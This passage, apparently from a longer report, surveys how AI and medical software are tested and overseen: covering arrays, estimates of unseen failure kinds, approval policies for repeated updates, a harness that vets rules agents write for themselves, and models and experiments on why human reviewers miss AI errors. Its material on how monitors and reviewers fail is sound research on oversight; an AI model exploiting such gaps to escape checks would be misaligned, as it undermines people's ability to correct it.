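The number of groups to test grows quickly when testers combine characteristics. Ten factors with three possible values each, such as a dry, wet or icy road, give 3¹⁰ or 59,049 combinations. Testing each combination on 299 cases without a failure would take 17.7 million cases. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) notes that the number of subgroups of people also grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and that limited data cannot guarantee fairness for all of them. A maker can reduce the number of combinations by restricting the conditions of use, but many usually remain.

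Software engineers often test combinations of a few factors instead of all of them. Consider weather (rain or dry), light (day or night) and road (city or motorway), which make eight combinations. Four tests cover every pair of values:

- rain, night, city
- rain, day, motorway
- dry, night, motorway
- dry, day, city

A set of tests like this is called a *covering array*. The number of tests it saves grows quickly with the number of factors. *Combinatorial Testing* reports that as few as 45 tests can cover all pairs of values for 20 factors with five values each, which have about 95 trillion combinations. Ten factors with three values each have 405 pairs of values and 3,240 triples. Each test covers 45 pairs and 120 triples, so covering every pair takes at least 9 tests and covering every triple takes at least 27.

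Whether this is enough depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a fault. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this from 1999 to 2004, partly by reviewing 15 years of medical device recalls. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. Neither that research nor later work found a failure that needed more than six, according to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in a web server, a single value triggered about 40% of failures, two values triggered another 30%, and three or fewer triggered almost 90%. Other studies it cites found that testing all pairs could identify between 50% and 97% of faults, and the low end of that range would be a poor result for a safety test.

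This evidence comes from conventional software and may not carry over to learned models. A conventional fault often appears every time its conditions occur, so one test can reveal it. A learned model may be right on most wet roads at night and wrong on a few, so testers need many cases for each pair of conditions. In a simulator, they could make every pair appear equally often. About 2,700 cases would then include 300 of each pair, and about 8,100 would include 300 of each triple. That is far fewer than 17.7 million, but each result averages over all the other factors and could hide a failure that needs four or five conditions at once. Failures that need seven conditions would also be rare in use, so their absence from recall records is weaker evidence than it looks. A covering array also includes only the factors that testers thought to list.

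### Cases of a kind nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how much their list leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses, uses only the cases seen so far:

**chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of cases**

Suppose the hospital sorts 1,000 admissions by age band, main illness and ward, and 60 of the resulting kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next patient belongs to a kind not yet seen is then about 6%. This is because, if each patient in turn were compared with the other 999, only the 60 who were the sole examples of their kind would count as new.

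Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing. Its mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of cases, so with 1,000 cases the typical error is at most about 3 percentage points. For safety, though, a kind of patient seen twice is hardly better tested than one never seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the method to the total probability of kinds seen too rarely to support a reliable result.

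In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to kinds of failure. Testers often check the results as they go and stop when the estimated risk looks low enough. This invalidates an ordinary confidence limit, because each check is another chance for the estimate to look low by luck. Their method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a chosen limit. Each session without a new kind increases the winnings, each new kind reduces them, and testers may stop when the winnings are large enough.

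Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 records of AI coding assistants, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 labelled sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. At the start, when every failure was new, the chance was only about 15%. Using an AI model to label most sessions reduced the verified labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

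The answer depends on how finely testers sort the cases. If they call almost every failure unique, the chance of a new kind may never fall much, and if they use three broad categories, it soon approaches zero. The method also ignores severity, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a rare fatal error counts the same as a rare nuisance. It does have one advantage for a system that changes often, which is that a count of the kinds of patient seen so far stays valid after the maker retrains the model, as long as the patients stay the same. If testers count kinds of failure instead, the count may no longer be valid, because the new version can fail in new ways.

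### Ashby's law and the number of overseers

Variety also affects the people who supervise a system as it runs. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out the *law of requisite variety* in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. This theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, may not settle how many supervisors a system needs, though it might seem to.

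Ashby describes a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The regulator's goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the regulator needs a different column each time it produces the same outcome in a new row. With c columns, it can produce the same outcome in at most c rows, so r rows lead to at least r/c different outcomes. For example, nine disturbances and three possible responses leave at least three outcomes. If variety is measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

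The proof is sound, but it is about the number of different responses, not the number of people. One nurse who knows 12 treatments has more variety than 12 nurses who can only call the same doctor. Ashby once expresses the law in numbers of people, writing that a dictator's control over a country amounts to "just 1 man-power", but he adds that this has yet to be tested.

The assumption about repeated outcomes also matters because, in real supervision, one response often deals with many disturbances, as when a driver brakes for a child, a dog or a fallen tree. Ashby extends the law to allow for this. If each outcome can appear k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(kc). *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by making its random movements faster or slower. *The Status of Requisite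 Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a "limited tautology" and argues that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss other means of control. Ashby writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment", so it cannot serve as evidence about workloads.

Ashby's book also describes two ways in which a regulator can manage with less than the law first seems to require. Disturbances may occur together, so their real variety is smaller than a list suggests. They may also repeat, and a person can then build a machine to respond to them. His example is a water bath that a draught, sunshine or a cold object may disturb. A year of 400 disturbances has 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, but a machine with three correct responses can handle all of them without further human action. Someone still has to discover the three disturbances and their remedies, and a new, fourth disturbance can appear.

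The law comes closest to a staffing rule where Ashby treats the regulator as a communication channel whose capacity limits how much it can control. If a remote supervisor can handle ten calls an hour and a fleet of cars sends thirty, each needing a separate decision, one supervisor is not enough. But the figure of ten would have to be measured from supervisors at work, and it would depend on how much of each call a program had already handled.

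## Simulations and data studies of repeated updates

The calculations so far mostly deal with one change at a time, but a maker that updates its product every three months makes 40 changes in ten years. Over that many changes, small losses can add up to real damage even if every version passes its test. This is called bio-creep, a term from trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Some researchers have studied the problem with simulated makers. Others have replayed years of hospital records to see how different ways of updating a model would have worked.

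### A decline in small steps

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, treat an update policy as a series of hypothesis tests. The maker keeps proposing new versions, and each must pass an acceptability test before it goes into use. The test compares the new version with an older one on several endpoints, such as sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition who correctly get no warning). The new version is acceptable if no endpoint is worse by more than the *non-inferiority margin* and at least one is better. The margin lets a maker accept a few more false alarms in exchange for a large gain in sensitivity.

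In one of the paper's simulations the margin is 5 percentage points. Each new version is worse than the current one by half the margin on one endpoint and better by a quarter of the margin on the other, and the endpoints swap places each time. Suppose that the invented hospital's alert starts at 80% on both:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable against the last version | Acceptable against the first version |
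|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | | |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | yes | yes |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | yes | no |
| 3 | 76.25% | 80% | yes | no |
| 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% | yes | no |
| 8 | 75% | 75% | yes | no |

Every version passes against its predecessor, because it loses only 2.5 points on one endpoint and gains 1.25 on the other. But over any two consecutive updates, each endpoint loses 2.5 points and regains 1.25, for a net loss of 1.25. With an update every three months, the alert would be 5 points worse on both endpoints after two years. After 12 years, both would be at 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Comparing each version with the original stops the decline at version 2, because that version isn't better than the original on either endpoint.

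A maker could propose such versions with good intentions. Feng and colleagues mention attempts to make a product simpler or cheaper by using fewer input variables, collecting the measurements differently or training a less complex model. Some of these changes would also make a product easier to oversee, but they need testing as much as any other update.

### Six policies and three makers

The paper compares six policies. Two involve no testing and either keep the original forever or approve every update. Two compare each update with a single earlier version at a 5% error rate, one using the last approved version and the other using the first. The remaining two compare each update with every previously approved version and limit how often mistakes may happen over a series of tests. The table gives average results from 50 runs with each of three simulated makers. The first maker's versions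 decline as in the example above. The second maker's versions improve for 15 periods, then alternate between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. The third maker always proposes a version that is 4 points better on both endpoints.

| Policy | Declining maker: final sensitivity | Alternating maker: final sensitivity | Improving maker: average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
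| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Test against the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit bad approvals relative to improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Neither of the two simple tests, against the first version or against the last, is safe with every maker. With the declining maker, testing against the last version let through about nine updates, and specificity fell by about as much as sensitivity. The other three tests let through about one update, consistent with the hand calculation. With the alternating maker, the test against the first version did worse than the test against the last. It approved more than 40 updates because the original was so weak that even a declining version could beat it.

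The two policies with error control did well with both these makers, but they approved good updates more slowly. The improving maker's product ended at about 80% under every policy that allowed updates, so the lower averages reflect the time patients spent with an older version. The delay was longer in another simulation, in which the maker retrained one model on a growing dataset. Sensitivity ended at about 95% whenever updates were allowed, but over the run it averaged 82.5% with error control and 92.2% when every update went straight into use.

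The tests also need many labels. The simulation with the declining maker provides 200 labelled cases in the first period and increases that number by ten each period, for a total of about 239,000 over 200 periods.

### An allowance for mistakes

The first error-controlled policy allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 periods. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. A test with a 1% error rate uses up 0.01 of this allowance until the test drops out of the window. If the maker proposes one version per period, about 15 tests share the allowance, so each can have an error rate of about 1.3%.

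A lower error rate requires more cases. By the usual approximation,

**cases needed ∝ (z + 0.84)²**

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the permitted error rate (1.64 for 5% and 2.22 for 1.3%), and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of approving a real improvement. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 1.3% requires about 1.5 times as many cases per test. If the allowance had to cover 200 proposals, each test would have an error rate of 0.1% and need 2.5 times as many cases as at 5%.

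With an unlimited window, the policy never gets any of its allowance back. The error rates of all future tests must add up to no more than 0.2, so they shrink towards zero, and the evidence needed for an approval grows without limit. A hospital with a steady supply of patients would eventually be unable to provide enough, and approvals would stop, which statisticians call "alpha-death". A finite window avoids this by allowing a few mistakes in every window.

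The second policy also regains allowance when a version proves better than the previous benchmark. A new benchmark has to be superior, so a maker can't gain allowance by switching back and forth between two equally good versions. The chance to regain allowance made little difference in the simulations. When improvement was slow, the maker often established no new benchmark within a window, and the two policies behaved almost the same.

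Feng and colleagues conclude that these automatic policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. The hours experts spend would then depend mostly on the review schedule, although each update would still need labelled cases.

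### How many updates one test set can support

A maker can save labels by testing several versions on the same cases, but then it learns from the results and may start fitting its product to those particular cases. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a maker that did this deliberately. The maker tested 50 versions, all worse than the original, on the same 100 cases, with a 10% error rate for each test. At least one bad version passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had really fallen by 0.025 on average. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to one without it.)

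In their remedy, the maker learns only whether each version passed. Each answer can still lead to a different next version, so there is one possible first test, two possible second tests, four possible third tests and so on. That makes 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests for T updates, or 32,767 for 15 updates. The simplest correction is again the Bonferroni correction, applied to all 32,767 tests. By the formula above, each test then needs about 6.4 times as many cases as a single test at a 10% error rate, but the maker collects them only once. Fifteen separate test sets would take 15 times as many cases as that single test.

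The amount of extra test data needed depends on how freely the maker can react to test results. With the simple correction, the size of the test set grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If the maker follows a fixed plan regardless of the results, the correction is for 15 tests instead of 32,767, and the test set needs to be only about 2.4 times as large. A predetermined change control plan could include a commitment to do this.

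The number of updates that one test set can support depends partly on how large the improvements are. In a simulation with 800 cases and up to 15 tests, the maker retrained its model on new data and most updates were beneficial. The simple correction approved an average of two updates. A method that carries over the unused allowance from each successful test to later tests approved 4.5. Accounting for the similarity between versions raised this to 5, and comparing them with versions from a plan fixed in advance raised it to 5.5. The final approved model had an AUC of about 0.80 under the last method and 0.75 under the simple correction. Feng and colleagues tried the methods on intensive care records, using 500 admissions to test up to 15 updates of a model that predicts low blood pressure. The methods ranked in the same order but differed less.

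Developers cannot use an old test set to evaluate a model version that needs a measurement the set does not include. The set also becomes less useful as patients change, which is often the reason for the update.

### When the patients change

The error-controlled policies assume that the better of two versions stays better. In one simulation in the 2019 paper, the better version changed from period to period, and the policy that limits bad approvals did worse than no updating. It approved versions that were better only temporarily, and final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version.

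In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposes a method that runs up to 12 approval strategies side by side, from immediate approval to very cautious testing, and gives more weight to those whose choices have worked well on recent labelled cases. Prediction errors are scored as a loss (lower is better), and the product can decline to make a prediction and take a fixed penalty instead. If the population changes by no more than a stated amount at each step, the method keeps the average loss below that penalty plus a margin. The guarantee is fairly loose, since the margin in the simulations was 60% of the penalty.

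The best fixed strategy varied across four simulated settings. Repeated testing did well with a stable population but badly when the population changed adversarially after each approval. The adaptive method, with 12 strategies to choose from, did at least as well as the best fixed strategy in each setting. It withheld predictions more often when the population changed adversarially than when it was stable. In a hospital, a clinician would have to handle those cases without the program, so some of the difficulty of testing updates would become extra work during patient care.

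Feng also used records of intensive care patients from a Boston hospital between 2009 and 2019. The locked model's loss in predicting deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Retraining every quarter and approving every new version kept the average loss at 0.075, while repeated testing and the adaptive method kept it at about 0.08. The tests made the results slightly worse because the retrained versions were usually good, but nobody could have known this beforehand. The hospital had also shifted the dates in the records to protect privacy, which probably hid some of the changes over time.

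### Recalibrate or retrain

A model that is not updated can develop large errors. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average risk EuroSCORE predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The same paper describes models for kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals that ranked patients by risk about equally well for nine years but increasingly overstated that risk.

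*Recalibration* addresses this kind of error. It moves the predicted risks up or down, and sometimes also changes how far apart they are, but leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used US lung transplant records to compare recalibration with full retraining. Their model predicts death within a year, and they tested it on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. The table shows the results of updating every quarter with only that quarter's patients. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a slope near zero means that patients with high and low predicted risks die at almost the same rate.

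| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated per update | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Shift all risks up or down | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Shift and stretch the risks | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Retrain fully | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Test first, then choose one of the above | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |

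Retraining did badly because each quarter had only about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 numbers. Retraining on the latest eight quarters instead improved the Brier score to 0.113 and the AUC to 0.602, about the same as with recalibration. Doing the simplest recalibration every two years instead of every quarter reduced the number of updates from 24 to 3 and raised the Brier score only from 0.113 to 0.114, although calibration got somewhat worse.

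The quarterly results depend on having survival data earlier than would be possible in practice. The researchers updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but it would take another year to learn whether the first group had survived.

Other studies also favour small updates, though not always. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* checked a hospital survival model every 500 patients and updated it when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. Every updating method reduced the gap by about 10 points compared with not updating, and the researchers chose recalibration because it needed fewer patients. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* cites a six-year study of a kidney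 injury model in which one retraining and two recalibrations, timed by monitoring, gave better calibration than yearly retraining.

In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, no method was best throughout. The study measured how well models ranked patients by their risk of dying from COVID-19, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Retraining scored 0.93 at the first evaluation and 0.91 at the second, while the model without updates scored 0.92 and then 0.94. A Bayesian update, which combines the old model with new data, scored 0.76 at the first evaluation. An update can make a model worse even when it uses current data and a standard method, so someone still has to test the result.

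### Software agents that write their own rules

An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks using other software, can change much faster than a hospital model. Some agents write rules for themselves after a failure. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that decides which of these rules an agent may keep. Where possible, the program replays up to three earlier failures and two earlier sessions that had gone well in some respect. The agent keeps a rule if the rule improves the result on a failure by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and doesn't lower any measured result by that much. This resembles the acceptability test for medical software, with 0.05 as the margin.

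Agents proposed 2,306 rules in 16 runs, and the program accepted 1,244. Of the 383 rules it rejected after a replay, 211 fixed the original failure but made something else worse. A check limited to the original failure would have accepted all 211. The true number of harmful rules may be higher, because two sessions are a small sample of what worked before.

Vetting rules one at a time did not always prevent performance from declining as rules accumulated. In one run, an agent using the GPT-5.6 Luna model initially scored 0.017 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same agent without learned rules. By the last quarter of the tasks it scored 0.016 lower, and its active rules had increased from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or the growing text may have distracted the model. A separate check of the whole set missed the decline because it only detected drops of at least 0.05 on stored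 cases, and this loss was small and spread over many tasks. This was the only clear decline among the five runs with such data, and three tended to improve over time.

The agents with vetted rules completed slightly more of their tasks in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not run the same agents with unvetted rules, so the benefit of the vetting itself is unknown. They report that running time rose by a factor of about 1.7 to 7 with vetting, although the times they list for individual runs imply 2 to almost 9. Spending on the models rose from $177 to $304. Most of the delay came from automatic scoring after each step, so an automated check that saves human hours can still be too slow for urgent decisions.

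### What simulated makers leave out

Researchers decide what a simulated maker proposes. The best policy in the 2019 study depended on whether the maker's versions got worse, alternated or improved, and simulation cannot show how common each pattern is among real companies. Commercial motives can also affect what companies propose. Feng and colleagues note that companies have modified drugs and other products to make comparison harder for competitors, extend patents or sell something as new. A company could also choose favourable endpoints or submit only the versions that did well in private tests.

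The simulated regulator is just as simple. It applies one rule to every proposal and receives correct labels on time. The error rates don't reflect that a real regulator can ask for more data, question the choice of margin or order a product off the market, or that it may have too few staff to look closely at each update.

The hospital studies use records of real patients whose outcomes were already known, so a new version could not change anyone's treatment or the data for the next update, and no nurse had to get used to it.

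## Models and experiments on the people who watch

Nurses who work with an alert learn when to doubt it, but an update can make that knowledge outdated. A better alert also gives them less reason to check it. Economists have modelled the cost of keeping people attentive as a system improves, and psychologists have measured how often attentive people miss things.

### Paying for attention

Suppose that an employer pays a reviewer to check a system's outputs. Checking one output costs the reviewer c in time and effort, the output is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer earns a bonus b for each error caught. If a check always reveals an error, checking pays only when

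**p × b > c, so b must exceed c / p**

If a check costs the reviewer $1, the bonus has to exceed $20 when 1 output in 20 is wrong, and $1,000 when 1 in 1,000 is wrong.

The employer pays the larger bonus less often, so the average cost stays at about $1 per output. The cost rises if the employer pays the bonus for any correct final output, whether the reviewer corrected it or it was already right. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the employer would then have to pay about $1,000 for almost every output to make checking worthwhile.

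Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 as the *human–AI contracting paradox*. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational employer might respond: delay adopting the better system, use it without a reviewer and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans reached a related result in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an employer who wants effort from a person is more likely to leave the decision to that person and invests less in the AI's reliability.

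Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general one. They assume that:

- The employer cannot see how much effort the reviewer makes.
- The reviewer knows the pay rule and the system's error rate, and weighs expected pay against the cost of effort.
- Each additional unit of effort costs at least as much as the last and catches no more errors than the last, and full effort catches every error.
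- Pay is never negative, so the employer cannot fine the reviewer for a mistake.

If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, and the reviewer doesn't mind risk, the expected pay per output must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. Yin and colleagues also give a lower limit for every other pay rule based on whether outputs are correct, which for the same reviewer grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the first limit becomes 100 times as high and the second doubles.

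The proof of the second limit requires one pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can pay only for batches that have no errors after review. If 1 output in 1,000 has an error, the employer could offer $1,600 for an error-free batch of 1,000. A reviewer who checks nothing has a 37% chance of being paid and expects about $590, while one who checks everything receives $1,600, at a cost of $1,000, and keeps $600. The employer pays $1.60 per output, and the same rate works for rarer errors if the batch is longer.

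But the employer then has to know the correct answer for every output in the batch. A bonus for caught errors has the same problem, because about 1,000 outputs must be labeled to find each error. If the labeling requires a specialist, an employer who could pay for all of it would have little need for the reviewer.

### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer occasionally, at random, show the reviewer a deliberately wrong output whose right answer the employer knows, and pay a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. If 1 output in 20 is a planted error and a check costs the reviewer $1, a bonus of just over $20 makes checking worthwhile. The employer then pays an average of about $1 per output, however rarely the system itself makes mistakes.

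In the paper's model, the reviewer chooses the effort e at which the gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

**ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)**

Here ρ is the share of planted errors, q(e) is the chance of catching an error, c(e) is the cost of effort, and primes denote the rate of change with effort. The system's error rate does not appear in the equation, so making the system more accurate doesn't reduce the reviewer's effort.

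The employer can alter a correct output or reuse a real mistake that someone has corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers, but reviewers may learn to recognize them and work hard only on those. Real mistakes are harder to recognize, but there may be too few of them. They also become less suitable after an update, because the new version may no longer make the old mistakes and may make others for which the employer has no examples.

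Yin and colleagues tested this payment scheme on data from an election survey and a study of proteins, but no reviewers took part. Assuming that reviewers would respond to pay in a particular way, the scheme reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein study. These figures don't show whether real people would respond as assumed. The paper's examples are mostly labelling tasks, in which a planted error can do no harm. A hospital could plant errors in archived scans, but a planted false reassurance about a patient on the ward would be dangerous if the nurse missed it.

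### An experiment with bonuses

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a related incentive on people. They begin with a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and working it out costs effort. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

**AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − effort cost / (reward + penalty)**

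If avoiding the effort is worth a tenth of the combined reward and penalty to the person, they defer to an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate. This happens even if they understand the AI and don't overrate it. Higher stakes reduce the effect only if they fall on the person who makes the effort.

The experiment had 180 participants, recruited online in the United States and split into three groups of 60. They had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories, and for each photograph they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The first group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they chose to classify the image themselves and got it right. The third also earned 3 pence, with a bonus of 6 pence only for images on which the AI had low confidence. Participants in every group could earn at most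 £1.80.

| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus on selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, images on which people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

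Both bonuses reduced direct acceptance, by 1.59 and 1.34 standard deviations. But with a bonus on every image, many participants chose to solve the image and then repeated the AI's answer. Some said they did this to collect the bonus. Others probably reached the same answer on their own, so the second row overstates gaming. The selective bonus raised accuracy on the images where people had the most to add, but participants reported more mental strain and completed about 7% fewer images than those without a bonus.

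The effects on accuracy are less certain than the paper's p-values suggest. The overall gain from the selective bonus was 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that size would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, which is compatible with chance. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, probably because of how they weighted participants. Even the gain of about 7 points on images where people do better than the AI, which is 0.25 standard deviations, would not be significant in an ordinary comparison. The fall in direct acceptance is large enough that it would be.

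### Overrating the system

Reviewers may also check too little because they overrate the system. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker with a fixed number of hours who decides how long to check each project. Longer checks make each project more likely to succeed but leave time for fewer projects. A better AI always increases the number of successful projects if the worker judges it correctly, but can reduce that number if the worker overrates it.

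The table gives an example calculated from their equations. Each project takes an hour to set up, and the worker believes that increasing the AI's scale (its size and computing power) helps twice as much as it really does.

| AI's success rate without checks | Rate the worker believes | Checking time the worker chooses | Successes per 100 hours, accurate worker | Successes per 100 hours, mistaken worker |
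|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.15 hours | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 18% | 33% | 0.53 hours | 35.1 | 33.8 |
| 29% | 50% | none | 38.2 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 75% | none | 50.0 | 50.0 |

In the third row, the worker stops checking too early, and the team does worse than the worker would alone. In the last row, even an accurate worker stops checking, although the AI fails half the time, because the model assigns a failed project zero value rather than a negative one. A missed cardiac arrest does harm, so the model describes office work better than patient care. Overrating the AI would do more damage if failures had negative value.

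Qi and Wang cite evidence that people both overrate and underrate AI. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. They took 19% longer, and still believed afterwards that the tools had saved time. As evidence of underrating, Qi and Wang cite a 2023 study by Filiz and colleagues, in which 71% of participants followed an algorithm in less serious decisions but only 51% did in more serious ones. Underrating a system wastes reviewers' time, but in the model it doesn't reverse the benefit of a better system.

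Experience may not correct these beliefs, because people see how a system's advice turns out when they follow it but often never learn whether it was right when they override it. Qi and Wang add that makers may replace systems faster than workers can learn about them.

### Watching for rare events

In the economic models, people choose how attentive to be. Psychologists have found that people also miss things when they are trying to be attentive. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His participants watched a pointer that moved in small steps around a blank dial and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

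People also miss more targets when the targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

If tools stand for a system's errors, a more reliable system need not be less safe, even though people miss a larger share of its errors. In 10,000 images, the first condition would include 5,000 tools, of which people would miss 350. The second would include 100, of which they would miss 30. But people would catch a tool in about every second image in the first condition and in only one of every 143 in the second. A reviewer of the more reliable system would therefore spend nearly all their time on outputs that were already correct.

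The laboratory result and the economic model therefore point in the same direction, but for different reasons. A larger bonus might persuade someone to check more carefully, but it may do little for a person who is already trying and has grown used to finding nothing. Planting errors could help with both problems because it makes errors more common and makes finding them profitable. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans for this purpose.

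### Good advice and wrong advice

Better AI advice can lead people to put in so much less effort that their judgments get worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations recruiters received about job candidates. According to the account quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 applicants, and those with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on each application, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically and became better at working with their AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

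Dell'Acqua's study is the closest experimental match to the contracting paradox, but it tests only part of it. It varied the quality of the AI and observed how effort responded, whereas Bastani and Cachon's result concerns the pay needed to restore that effort. Holstein and colleagues varied pay but gave everyone the same AI. An experiment testing the full paradox would have to vary both pay and AI quality, and include error rates low enough for the 1/p effect to matter.

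*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people also made less effort when the AI was confident. Overall, though, participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases on which it was confident and give people the rest along with its predictions, although showing them the predictions added almost no benefit. This policy would save many hours of review, but nobody would check the confident cases for mistakes, which is a serious gap if the model becomes overconfident after an update or with an unfamiliar group of patients.

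*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows the danger of wrong advice most clearly. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

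The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a product. In the economic model, errors this frequent should give people a strong reason to check, yet many radiologists still followed the wrong advice. One explanation is that the first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had learned to trust a system that then got worse, much as happens when a model drifts or an update goes wrong. According to Qi and Wang, a later study by Marcoccia and colleagues (2026) similarly found that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

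### When an update moves the errors

A person who knows where a system fails can check it much less. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), studied what happens to that knowledge when the system changes. Online workers played a game in which they repeatedly chose whether to accept an AI's recommendation or do the task themselves, and they gradually learned when the AI was wrong. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate version. If the new version made errors where the old one had been reliable, the worker and AI together could perform worse than before.

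The paper measures this with a *compatibility score*:

**compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right**

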